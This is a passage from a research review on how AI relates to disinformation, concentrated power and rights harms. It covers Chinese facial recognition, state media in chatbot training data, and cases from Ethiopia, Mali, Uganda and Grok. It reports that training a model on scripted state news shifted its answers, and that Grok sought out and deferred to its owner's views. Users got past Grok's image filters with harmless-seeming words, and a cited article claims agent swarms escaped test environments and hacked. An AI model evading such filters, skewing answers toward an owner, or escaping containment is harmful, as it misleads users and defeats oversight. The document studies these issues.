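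Concentrated power is harder to study in an experiment, because researchers can give participants a slanted chatbot but can't recreate a country in which one company owns all the chatbots. They could partly simulate this by letting some participants switch to a competing assistant while others had to keep the slanted one. If hidden persuasion had a larger effect on the people who could not switch, that would be evidence that competition limits the harm.

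### Rival persuaders, institutions and time

Each conversation in the debating experiments had only one persuader, but voters in an election hear from both sides. If one side's effect were subtracted from the other's, a campaign using AI would gain about 5 points against one using elite debaters, and two campaigns with equally good AI would cancel each other out. Voters might instead stick with the first argument they heard, or stop listening to both sides. The experiments cannot show which of these would happen, so AI's lead over human persuaders is a poor estimate of how much a campaign would gain by using it.

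The experiments also leave out institutions. Dan gave some participants a fact check, but in a real scandal a journalist has to notice the fake, investigate it and reach the same audience before the vote. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect AI to delay such corrections, but an experiment that supplies the correction itself cannot test this.

Comparing people within one society can also miss harm that affects everyone. If years of fakes have made a whole country distrustful, both groups in an experiment start out distrustful, and comparing them won't reveal the change. Researchers would have to compare whole towns, for example by helping randomly chosen local newspapers check suspicious videos and then tracking trust and voting in each town for years.

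The effect of repetition is also unknown, because participants in the liar's dividend experiments saw a politician dismiss a scandal as fake only once or twice. Voters who heard such denials many times might stop believing the politician. Or they might give up trying to work out which scandals were real, which would help every politician with something to hide.

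## Studies of governments that use AI to censor and surveil

Researchers cannot randomly assign surveillance or censorship to countries, so they have to study what governments chose to do. Police buy more surveillance equipment where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would find the most cameras in the places with the most protests, and might suggest that cameras cause unrest. Statisticians call this mistake reverse causation, because the unrest is really the cause and not the effect.

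### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used Chinese government contracts to study whether an authoritarian government and an AI industry could strengthen each other. They suspected that facial recognition would help the government suppress unrest, and that government contracts would help the industry develop more software.

Their data on unrest came from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news articles. It lists 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. To find purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts and identified 28,023 between security agencies, mainly the police, and facial recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. They then matched unrest to purchases by quarter and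 by prefecture, usually a city and the area around it.

Prefectures with more unrest in one quarter bought more facial recognition for their police in the next. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest (about 18 events) was associated with an increase of 0.2 standard deviations in purchases (roughly 0.7 of a contract), compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Purchases rose mostly in the quarter after the unrest and were only slightly higher just before it, which suggests that police were reacting to the unrest.

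A common cause could still explain this pattern. A factory closure, for example, might lead workers to protest and officials to expand the police budget. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate the effect of protests. Suppose protests have broken out elsewhere in China and people in two cities are equally angry, but a thunderstorm keeps people at home in one while people in the other protest. The storm has nothing to do with local politics, so if police in the dry city later buy more facial recognition, the protest is the likely reason. An algorithm picked the combinations of weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. When the researchers counted only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

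The true effect is probably smaller than that, because the method splits the data at random and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24 SD. But every alternative method reported in the paper also gave a positive effect, so we can be fairly confident of its direction.

After unrest, police also bought more high-resolution cameras. Forces that had bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards the situation Davidson and colleagues fear, in which a ruler no longer depends on large numbers of police who might refuse an order.

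### Whether the purchases worked

Police had bought the most facial recognition in places prone to unrest, so Beraja and colleagues couldn't measure its effect just by comparing protest levels between places. They used the weather again, and measured how much unrest rose when it favoured protest. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather that was 1 standard deviation (SD) more favourable raised unrest by 0.92 SD. Where police had accumulated 1 SD more AI, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 SD, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had built up both AI and cameras. Cameras without the software did not reduce unrest, so the two tools seem to interact.

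Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, had no clear effect on unrest, so the result doesn't just reflect differences in how rich or modern local governments are. The result also didn't depend on how much unrest a place had seen before or how likely its leaders were to win promotion.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With all the economic controls, the estimated reduction is 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 54%. The effect is limited to times when protest was likely. In average conditions, an extra standard deviation of police AI was associated with a fall in unrest of less than 0.01 standard deviations. Facial recognition seems to have made surges of protest smaller without making places calmer in general, although its effect in ordinary times may be hard to see because police bought it where they expected unrest.

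This study measures only unrest that journalists reported. If police who invested in surveillance also became better at stopping news reports, protests would appear to fall even if they didn't. Beraja and colleagues point out that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, although censors care more about some of these than others. That makes censorship a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it.

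### What the suppliers gained

The contracts also helped the companies. Beraja and colleagues followed firms whose first police contract came from a prefecture where unrest had just been above the median. Within two years, these firms had registered about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Roughly half of the additional products were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts.

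Firms with police contracts produced between 4 and 10 more products, depending on the method, than firms with contracts from non-police agencies in similarly restless places. One likely reason is that police contracts give firms access to huge numbers of faces, and firms can use what they learn from them in other products. Police contracts from calm places encouraged commercial software about as much as those from restless places, so unrest seems to help the industry mainly by increasing the number of police contracts.

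Firms with these contracts also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. That increase is larger than the share of these firms that exported anything (1%) because the calculation gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, so it mostly describes large corporate groups. The result still matters for other countries, since an autocrat can buy the software without having an AI industry.

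The study by Beraja and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to measuring a feedback loop between concentrated power and rights harms. Unrest leads police to buy surveillance, which takes privacy from everyone it covers. The surveillance limits later unrest, which protects the people in power, and the contracts enlarge the industry that will supply the next generation of tools. But the study didn't test whether the new software made later surveillance cheaper or more effective. Without that evidence, nobody can calculate the loop's gain, meaning how much new harm each cycle produces. The loop may also limit itself, because if surveillance prevented every protest, police would lose the motive the study identified for buying more.

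The results come from one technology in one country, China, which has both a powerful state and a large AI industry. In much poorer countries, such as Ethiopia or Mali, any benefit to innovation would probably go to a foreign supplier. Even for China, Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main source of the government's stability, or that repression is the main source of the country's success in AI.

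### State media in the training data of chatbots

Governments can influence chatbots that they neither own nor regulate, because developers train models on web text and governments publish a great deal of it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence through six studies, five of them about China. The researchers collected articles that Chinese newspapers had printed from government scripts, and others from an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models.

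About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, which is 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

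Companies don't publish what they train their commercial models on, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorised. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles. The models completed 3% to 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The articles, or copies of them, were probably in the models' training data.

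The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They trained Llama 2, a model that anyone can download and modify, further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news about the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China "is a democratic country".

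This experiment provides the best evidence of cause and effect in the six studies, because the researchers controlled the model's training text. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in commercial products, because Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese, and a few thousand articles added at the end of training may matter more than the same articles scattered through trillions of words.

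Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. The pattern also appeared in answers to questions from real users.

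The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to more than 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the local language. Comparing the local language with Chinese or Spanish instead of English gave similar results. Waight and colleagues also repeated three of the six studies on the newest models available at publication and found the same pattern.

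The comparison between countries can't show by itself that state media are responsible. People in some countries with a controlled press may sincerely admire their governments and write favourably about them. Others may write favourably out of fear, in which case the government would still be the cause, but not through its own articles. In addition, a language model, not a person, judged which answers were more favourable. The Chinese experiments make the state media explanation much more believable, but Waight and colleagues did not repeat them for any of the 37 countries, which do not include China.

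These studies support the link from concentrated power to disinformation, although favourable coverage can be accurate and a developer who passes it on may not intend to deceive anyone. The damage comes partly from hiding the source, which readers of a state newspaper know but readers of a chatbot's answer don't. Experiments have shown that slanted chatbots can change opinions, but no study has yet traced a government's message from its newspapers through a chatbot to a change in a reader's views.

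### Independent publishers are leaving the web crawl

State-controlled outlets may gain influence over AI even if they publish no more than before. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, in FineWeb, another large collection of web text. Among English pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share jumped in 2016 because the number of controlled pages increased, but the latest jump came mainly from independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages.

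This rise is less alarming than it sounds. State media of all kinds made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows that government-controlled outlets grew from about 0.14% to about 0.18% of all English pages. The main change was the loss of independent broadcasters. The size of the rise also depends on classification, because the "controlled" group includes the American broadcaster Voice of America, whose parent agency counted as independent until 2025. With labels from 2022, the controlled share of state media pages rises from 33% to 82%.

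The risk is greater in languages with little text online. State media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and in both languages more than half of the state media pages came from controlled outlets. State media can also affect a chatbot after training if the chatbot searches for documents before answering. When Li and colleagues had models consult a country's state media about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was largest for media in English, which governments produce for foreigners.

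Vincent and colleagues predicted something similar from economic theory. Publishers who depend on income from their journalism have reason to withhold it from AI companies, while a government that wants influence has good reason to give its articles away. Developers can filter out state propaganda, but filtering can't supply the articles that censored journalists never wrote. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one multilingual model's developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data. They argue that on some subjects, Russian web text reflects a single official view because the law suppresses the alternatives.

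### Whether the harms rise together

China may be unusual, so we should also look for the same links in many other countries. The V-Dem Institute, at the University of Gothenburg, measures democracy by asking more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to score their countries on hundreds of questions. In the institute's latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) found that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Governments in 32 of the 44 were censoring the media, and governments in 30 were repressing civil society, such as charities and campaign groups.

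At least 18 of those countries must have had both problems, since 32 and 30 add up to 18 more than 44. But if censorship and repression were unrelated, about 22 countries would be expected to have both. The totals therefore can't show whether the two occur together more often than by chance.

The comparison is also partly circular. V-Dem's democracy index includes freedom of the media and of civil society, so a country that censors its press moves towards autocracy by definition. Researchers would need to compare separate measures of censorship and of government control over the courts to learn, for example, whether the first helps bring about the second.

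In the previous edition, published in 2025, the V-Dem Institute reported that half of the countries becoming more autocratic were increasingly using government disinformation, and that polarisation was rising in a quarter of all countries. Its press release *Restrictions to freedom of expression as democracy loses ground* went further and stated that disinformation and polarisation "fuel democratic backsliding". The totals alone don't support that causal claim. A leader who wants to stay in power may spread lies and weaken the courts at the same time, and that aim would then be the cause of both.

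Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, also reports widespread decline. Its *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026) found that conditions worsened in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35. Over two decades, the steepest falls were in media freedom, personal expression and due process (the right to fair legal treatment). Its separate internet report, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), found that internet freedom had declined in 16 of 38 countries and improved in 8. Freedom House (2025) had counted 27 declines and 17 improvements a year earlier, but it then stopped covering 34 countries, so the two counts aren't comparable.

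These reports show that several rights are deteriorating in many of the same years, but they don't isolate the effect of AI. The decline began long before governments had chatbots or cheap facial recognition, so AI can't have started it, though it could be making it worse.

### Which comes first

If disinformation led to concentrated power and then to rights harms, one would expect them to appear in that order. In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022) looked for a typical sequence when democracies decline. They used V-Dem data on 69 episodes of decline from 1900 to 2021 and compared 31 measures in pairs to see which usually fell earlier. Checks by other parts of the state, such as courts and legislatures, tended to weaken first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections.

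Events in the United States in 2025 fit this order. Nord and colleagues found that Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third on their scale in one year, while the quality of elections stayed the same. But Staffan Lindberg, who founded V-Dem and coauthored the study by Sato and colleagues, has said that freedom of expression is "often first to be attacked". His statement could be consistent with the typical order if the order has many exceptions or has changed since 1900.

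The order is therefore a poor guide to causes. A president might weaken the courts first because they would otherwise overturn a censorship law, which would make the first step a cause of the second. Or the president might start with whatever is easiest. Because the 31 measures describe checks on government, the order also doesn't show whether disinformation or polarisation came before all of them.

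A law against disinformation can itself harm rights. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to spread disinformation generated with AI. In May 2026, according to Vesteinsson, the authorities used the law to arrest two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the state's governor of corruption. The governor said that AI had generated the video. If the video was genuine, he benefited from the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake, and also had police powers behind him. Even if the video was fake, the state apparently arrested the journalists for covering it.

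### How far to trust expert scores

V-Dem and Freedom House rely on human judgement because press freedom and government disinformation can't be measured directly. An expert who has read that a country is in decline may lower its scores on several questions, even if only one thing has changed. The harms would then seem to rise together because the same people rated them. Asking different experts about each harm would reduce the problem, although they would probably still read the same news.

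The two organisations can also give different impressions of the same country. Nord and colleagues found freedom of expression and the media in the United States at its lowest level in 60 years. Vesteinsson left the country's internet freedom score unchanged at 73 out of 100, after a three-point fall the year before. The reports cover different periods and subjects, so both could be right. But a researcher testing whether AI had damaged American rights that year could get opposite answers depending on the score used.

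Nord and colleagues find that the average level of democracy has fallen by 10% from its 2012 peak if every country has equal weight, and by 30% from a 2003 peak if every person does, partly because India, with its huge population, has become an autocracy on their scale.

A better test would follow countries that acquired the same surveillance technology at different times. It would be stronger evidence than a comparison of totals if unrest and press freedom fell soon after each purchase, but not in similar countries that had yet to buy. But governments choose when to buy, so researchers would still need an outside factor, like the weather in China, to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the trouble that prompted the purchase.

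### Surveillance and propaganda that failed

Sheikh Hasina governed Bangladesh for more than a decade with extensive censorship and surveillance, and regularly cut off the internet during opposition rallies. A mass uprising removed her in August 2024 anyway. Bangladesh then had the largest improvement in internet freedom of any country that Freedom House assessed, two years in a row.

Hasina's fall is consistent with the Chinese results, in which facial recognition reduced surges of unrest but did not eliminate them. She might have fallen sooner without surveillance. But the case shows that a government can have all these tools and still lose power, which matters for Bales's fear that AI could help rulers keep control indefinitely. Abuses continued after her fall. By May 2026, more than 280 journalists faced politically motivated charges, mostly over coverage that seemed too sympathetic to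 her party. After online rumours that two independent newspapers favoured India, mobs burned down their offices.

Surveillance and censorship did not prevent protests from spreading across Iran in January 2026, though the government survived. The authorities killed thousands of people, imprisoned around 50,000 and shut down almost the entire internet for 20 days. They would have had less need to do this if they could have quietly identified and deterred protesters. Shutting down the internet also deprives the police of information they could have gathered from people's messages and posts.

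There is less evidence on whether AI propaganda backfires. Waight and colleagues measured how chatbots answered, not how readers reacted. A reader who doubts that China is a democracy may stop trusting a chatbot that says it is. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose assistant secretly argued with them became less willing to keep using it. Those people could choose another assistant, but someone who reads only Uyghur or Belarusian has far fewer sources to compare.

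## Documented cases in which several harms occurred together

National figures can show that censorship and disinformation rose in the same years, and tracing a single case can sometimes show whether one led to the other. This section covers Ethiopia, Mali, Uganda, the chatbot Grok and an attack on the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub because, in each case, someone has documented at least two of the three harms and a source traces how one affected another. Cases chosen this way can't show how often harms combine, because the selection leaves out every case in which one harm didn't lead to another. Recent elections in which AI apparently didn't do the great damage people expected help balance the selection.

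### A state campaign in Ethiopia

Ethiopia and Mali have much in common, including armed conflict, a restricted press and widespread distrust of institutions. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares the two because the government organises influence operations in Ethiopia, while many rival groups compete in Mali.

From 2020 to 2022, Ethiopia's government fought a civil war against the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party that ran the northern region of Tigray. Officials and their supporters used Twitter to portray the party as a threat to the country's survival and Western criticism as neo-colonial interference. Ethiopians abroad joined in. Some hashtags came to spread dehumanising language about the other side, and researchers call these "hatetags".

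Ethiopia's government has long relied on censorship, internet shutdowns and direct repression. It now also tries to control what people talk about, using a "media army", paid activists and influencers, and coordinated messages. Officials have adopted the language of fact-checking. More recently, former officials and pro-government accounts have spread AI-generated images, videos, voices and music that promote the country's campaign for access to the Red Sea.

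In this case, concentrated power produces disinformation. Pressure on fact-checkers, which is a rights harm, has steered them away from sensitive political claims and probably makes the disinformation more effective. Researchers have good evidence that the state organises the campaign, but it is much harder to know whom it has persuaded. Some of the material, such as a patriotic song about the sea, need not contain a false claim and so isn't disinformation.

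War is the most obvious alternative explanation, because a government at war has reason to censor and to spread propaganda even if neither helps the other. The Red Sea campaign is some evidence against this, because it continued after the Tigray war ended, but Ethiopia was still not at peace because of fighting in the Amhara region.

The killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, suggests how disinformation can lead to a rights harm. In November 2021, gunmen shot him outside his home in Bahir Dar after Facebook posts had identified him and made false accusations against him. His son sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya, arguing that its recommendation algorithm had helped such posts to spread. In 2025 a Kenyan court ruled that it could hear the case, but it did not find that the posts caused the killing. Tigrayans in the area were already in danger, and the gunmen might have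 targeted him without the posts.

### A contest among many groups in Mali

Military officers seized power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021. In March 2022 their government suspended the French broadcasters RFI and France 24 after RFI reported alleged abuses by the army. In a survey that Schroeder and colleagues cite, about 68% of journalists and media workers worried about censorship or censored themselves, particularly on security and justice. Bloggers, activists and other citizens therefore report much of the war on social media, where a claim can spread before anyone verifies it. The army, Tuareg-led movements, the jihadist group JNIM, foreign governments and military contractors all promote their own versions of events there.

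In April 2022, French troops handed over their base at Gossi to the Malian army. Two days later, an account in the name of a former Malian soldier posted pictures of bodies in the sand and blamed the French, none of which required AI. France then released drone footage that it said showed Russian mercenaries burying the bodies.

In Mali, censorship worsens disinformation mainly, rather than the reverse, because it removes the people who could check a claim. But even a free press would struggle to reach some parts of the country, which are dangerous and remote, and rival armies spread propaganda in most wars. Censorship therefore probably makes false stories last longer but doesn't cause people to invent them.

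AI would probably affect Ethiopia and Mali differently. Ethiopia's government already has the staff and supporters to run a campaign, so text and video that are cheaper to produce could strengthen its hold on power. In Mali, every side could use the same tools and none might gain an advantage, but citizens would find it even harder to learn what had happened. The contrast is only partial, because state-aligned accounts also have concentrated influence on Malian Twitter.

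Schroeder and colleagues chose Mali because they expected AI manipulation to do especially serious damage there. The case is therefore useful for studying how AI manipulation causes harm, but it is weak evidence of how common the same mechanisms are elsewhere.

### AI swarms and the operations that exist now

The greatest fear in both countries is "AI swarms". These are groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, share a goal, divide up the work and adapt to people's reactions with little human direction. Schroeder and colleagues say there is no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

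They describe four levels of AI use. At the first, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, they direct a set of invented personas. At the third, agents adjust their own messages and targets, and at the fourth, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. Ethiopia's Red Sea material fits the first level. A report on Rwanda identified a pro-government network on X that used AI, but producing a large volume of AI text is not enough to make a network a swarm.

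Agents can already coordinate in large numbers. According to an *Atlantic* article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026), swarms of agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks. An influence campaign in Mali or Ethiopia also needs local knowledge and accounts that people trust. Models perform worse in many African languages than in English, so Schroeder and colleagues expect people and AI to work together before fully autonomous swarms appear. The same weakness hampers software that detects hate speech or coordinated accounts, so defenders may also struggle in these languages.

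Limited internet access also reduces the direct reach of such campaigns. About 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used source of news in 38 countries surveyed. But journalists, officials and religious leaders are more likely to be online. If they repeat a false story on the radio, listeners don't get the clues that might have revealed where it came from.

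### Uganda's block on Facebook

Uganda offers unusually clear evidence that one harm led to another. Shortly before the general election of January 2021, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated deception. The government then blocked Facebook, and President Yoweri Museveni said in a televised speech that the company had taken sides against his party.

The rights harm came from the government's retaliation against Facebook for trying to stop the disinformation, not from the disinformation itself. Millions of people who had nothing to do with the fake accounts lost access to Facebook. A government with less power over internet providers could not have retaliated this way.

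Uganda had also blocked social media during its 2016 election, so it might have done so again whatever Facebook did. That precedent could explain the general shutdown, but not why the government kept Facebook blocked when it lifted restrictions on other social networks in February 2021. Generative AI had no known part in the case, so the case is better evidence of how governments respond to moderation than of what AI adds to such harms.

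### Grok's political answers

Elon Musk controls both xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, and the social network X, where people use it. The two businesses came under one parent company in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired that parent in February 2026. Musk can therefore influence both what Grok tells people and the platform where millions of them see it.

Grok's answers about politics changed several times in 2025. In February it briefly blocked results saying that Elon Musk and President Trump spread misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for an unapproved change to the chatbot's instructions (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In July, after Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", xAI told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid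 politically incorrect claims. Grok then published antisemitic posts that invoked Hitler, according to PolitiFact.

The *New York Times* repeatedly asked Grok 41 political questions, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. Changes in Grok's answers often followed comments by Musk. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025).

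Comparing answers to the same questions before and after a change in instructions provides good evidence that the instructions mattered. The moves to the left suggest that an owner's control is imprecise. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts. xAI gave a different explanation for this behaviour, saying that the model had inferred it should agree with its owner, The Decoder reported. The company then instructed Grok to reason independently.

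These tests show that people at one company could change the political answers on a large network within days. The tests measured answers rather than readers' beliefs, and a shift to the right or left isn't disinformation in itself. The antisemitic posts also connect the company's control over answers to a rights harm, because they attacked people for belonging to a minority.

### Grok's sexualised images

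The more serious rights harm began in late December 2025. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada under the country's privacy law, describes what happened. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people. Users could also ask Grok's account to alter a picture in a public thread, where everyone could see the result. Many asked for sexualised images of real people, including children. Some got past the filters with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

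The companies began investigating on December 28, but took more than ten days to introduce technical measures against the images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that about 3 million of the images appeared from December 29 to January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. Some news reports gave a figure of 1.8 million. The Canadian office took no position on the number.

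Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, examined over 20,000 of Grok's images from the last week of December and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing. According to Computer Weekly, 81% of those people appeared to be women. xAI restricted Grok's account on X on January 8, and on January 13 and 14 the share of images with minimal clothing was down to almost 10%. The drop suggests that stronger safeguards were possible from the start, though public attention may also have discouraged some users.

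Joint control of the chatbot and the network put an image generator in front of a huge audience. The Canadian office found that the problem arose mainly on X, through Grok's public account. The companies had assessed parts of the system but missed a danger that came from combining them. xAI had decided that the public account needed no privacy assessment of its own because it only gave people another way to use existing services. X's assessment covered an older image model until March 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) adds that X's three annual risk reports to the European Union never mentioned Grok.

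Common ownership may still not be the cause of the harm. When Grok first offered images on X in August 2024, it used another company's model, so separate firms can build much the same product by contract. Carelessness is a simpler explanation. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A separately owned network with equally weak safeguards might have done as much harm, although it would have been freer to drop a supplier that was producing illegal images on it.

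In this case, a rights harm also contributed to fabricated content. Someone who posted a holiday photograph for friends unknowingly supplied the material for a sexual fake. The companies argued that users are primarily responsible for what they generate. The Canadian office disagreed because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. In June 2026 it found that both companies had broken the law by using personal information without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose.

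The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) explains that the commissioner has no power to issue orders. This limited the force of the finding. The office recommended suspending Grok's image generator until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies replied that a suspension wasn't warranted, but they agreed to independent audits.

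European regulators have stronger powers but had not reached decisions on Grok as of the latest reports. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January 2026 and moved to its decision phase in October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the people shown had not consented. The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 to decide whether X had properly assessed and reduced Grok's risks (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It was still open in early December.

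According to IT-Online, the commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for giving researchers too little access to its data. A company that controls both a chatbot and a social network can also make it harder for outsiders to find out how the two work together.

### A fake video and a journalist's self-censorship

Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, had often criticised the country's ruling party. In April 2018, after she commented publicly on the rape and murder of a young girl, anonymous accounts spread fake tweets in her name. Then a pornographic video circulated with her face on another woman's body. People then published her telephone number, and she received many rape and death threats.

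Ayyub later wrote that the video had made her censor herself and post much less online. Her account is direct evidence that disinformation limited a journalist's free expression. The video could humiliate her even if viewers didn't believe it. She continued to work as a journalist, so the video pushed her out of only part of public life.

The effect of the video cannot be separated from that of the published telephone number and the threats. They probably interacted, since the video gave strangers a reason to harass Ayyub and they could use the number to do it. If the harassment protected the ruling party from criticism, it also strengthened people in power, but nobody has proved who made the video.

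Other women respond to abuse in similar ways. In a 2020 survey by UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, 30% of women journalists who had experienced online violence said they censored themselves on social media, and 20% said they withdrew from all online interaction. The survey covered every kind of online abuse, so its results don't isolate the effect of deepfakes. Making a deepfake video took some skill in 2018, whereas Grok's users needed only a photograph and a short request to make an image. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that Grok's images included politicians. Researchers could learn more by tracking how many women in politics stand for election again after an attack and comparing that rate with their colleagues'.

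### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to clone the voice with AI. People feared that such cheap fakes would keep voters at home, weaken elections and help the wrong people into power.

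Little of this happened. Biden won easily, even though supporters had to write in his name. State investigators traced the calls within about two weeks. Eighteen days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered AI voices. It later fined Kramer $6 million, and the telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million.

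In the criminal case, however, a jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. The affair led to a clearer rule, but its deterrent effect was mixed.

The attack was also easy to defeat because Biden faced no serious rival and the White House could deny the call immediately. A candidate for county office might have no spokesperson, and national reporters would not investigate. The case is good evidence that institutions can stop a crude fake in a prominent race, but weak evidence that they could do so in a small one.

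### AI in the elections of 2024

Most assessments of the 2024 elections found that AI had mattered little, although The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that people had expected the "first AI election". Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during major elections that year. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but independent researchers reached similar conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from elections around the world and judged that half were not deceptive. The deceptive ones could usually have been made cheaply without AI.

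The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, but attributed this partly to a lack of data on how such content affects voters. Counts of popular fakes also leave out private messages and small local contests. These studies are strong evidence that a large volume of AI disinformation did not decide major elections, but much weaker evidence that it had no small effects.

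Fear of manipulation can affect an election too. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled the presidential election after the first round. Its reasons included the opaque use of digital technology and AI in a campaign that had helped an outsider win that round. Supporters thought the decision protected voters from manipulation, while critics thought it took away people's votes. The public evidence pointed mainly to coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, so it is uncertain how much AI contributed.

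### The US midterms of November 2026

By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements. More than $137 million had been spent on them, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported these figures in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project considered its total "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns.

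One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". El-Sayed is Muslim, so the image may encourage prejudice against Muslims as well as mislead voters about him. This is a plausible link from disinformation to a rights harm, but the image alone isn't evidence that anyone was treated worse because of it.

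The total averages more than $600,000 per advertisement, most of which probably paid for airtime rather than AI. It shows that campaigns became much more willing to use AI, but it does not show that AI won them votes. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect was "yet to be seen". No federal law regulated the use of AI in political advertisements.

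Voters also encountered AI less visibly, in search summaries and chatbot answers. In a survey of voters reported by Xinhua, one in five planned to use AI to research a race, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Organisations on the left and right now study chatbots' answers about candidates, and some advise campaigns on how to influence those answers. Meanwhile, AI companies were spending millions to lobby against laws they opposed and to influence the elections. Power over AI tools, power over their answers and political spending were all present in the same election. Showing that they reinforced each other would require data on voters and legislators, and these reports all date from before the vote.

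### What incident databases add

Incident databases collect many more cases than a researcher could investigate one by one. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit organisation, gathers news reports about each event and records who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects incidents from the news automatically. A researcher can use these records to find similar events in several countries and work out the order in which each one unfolded.

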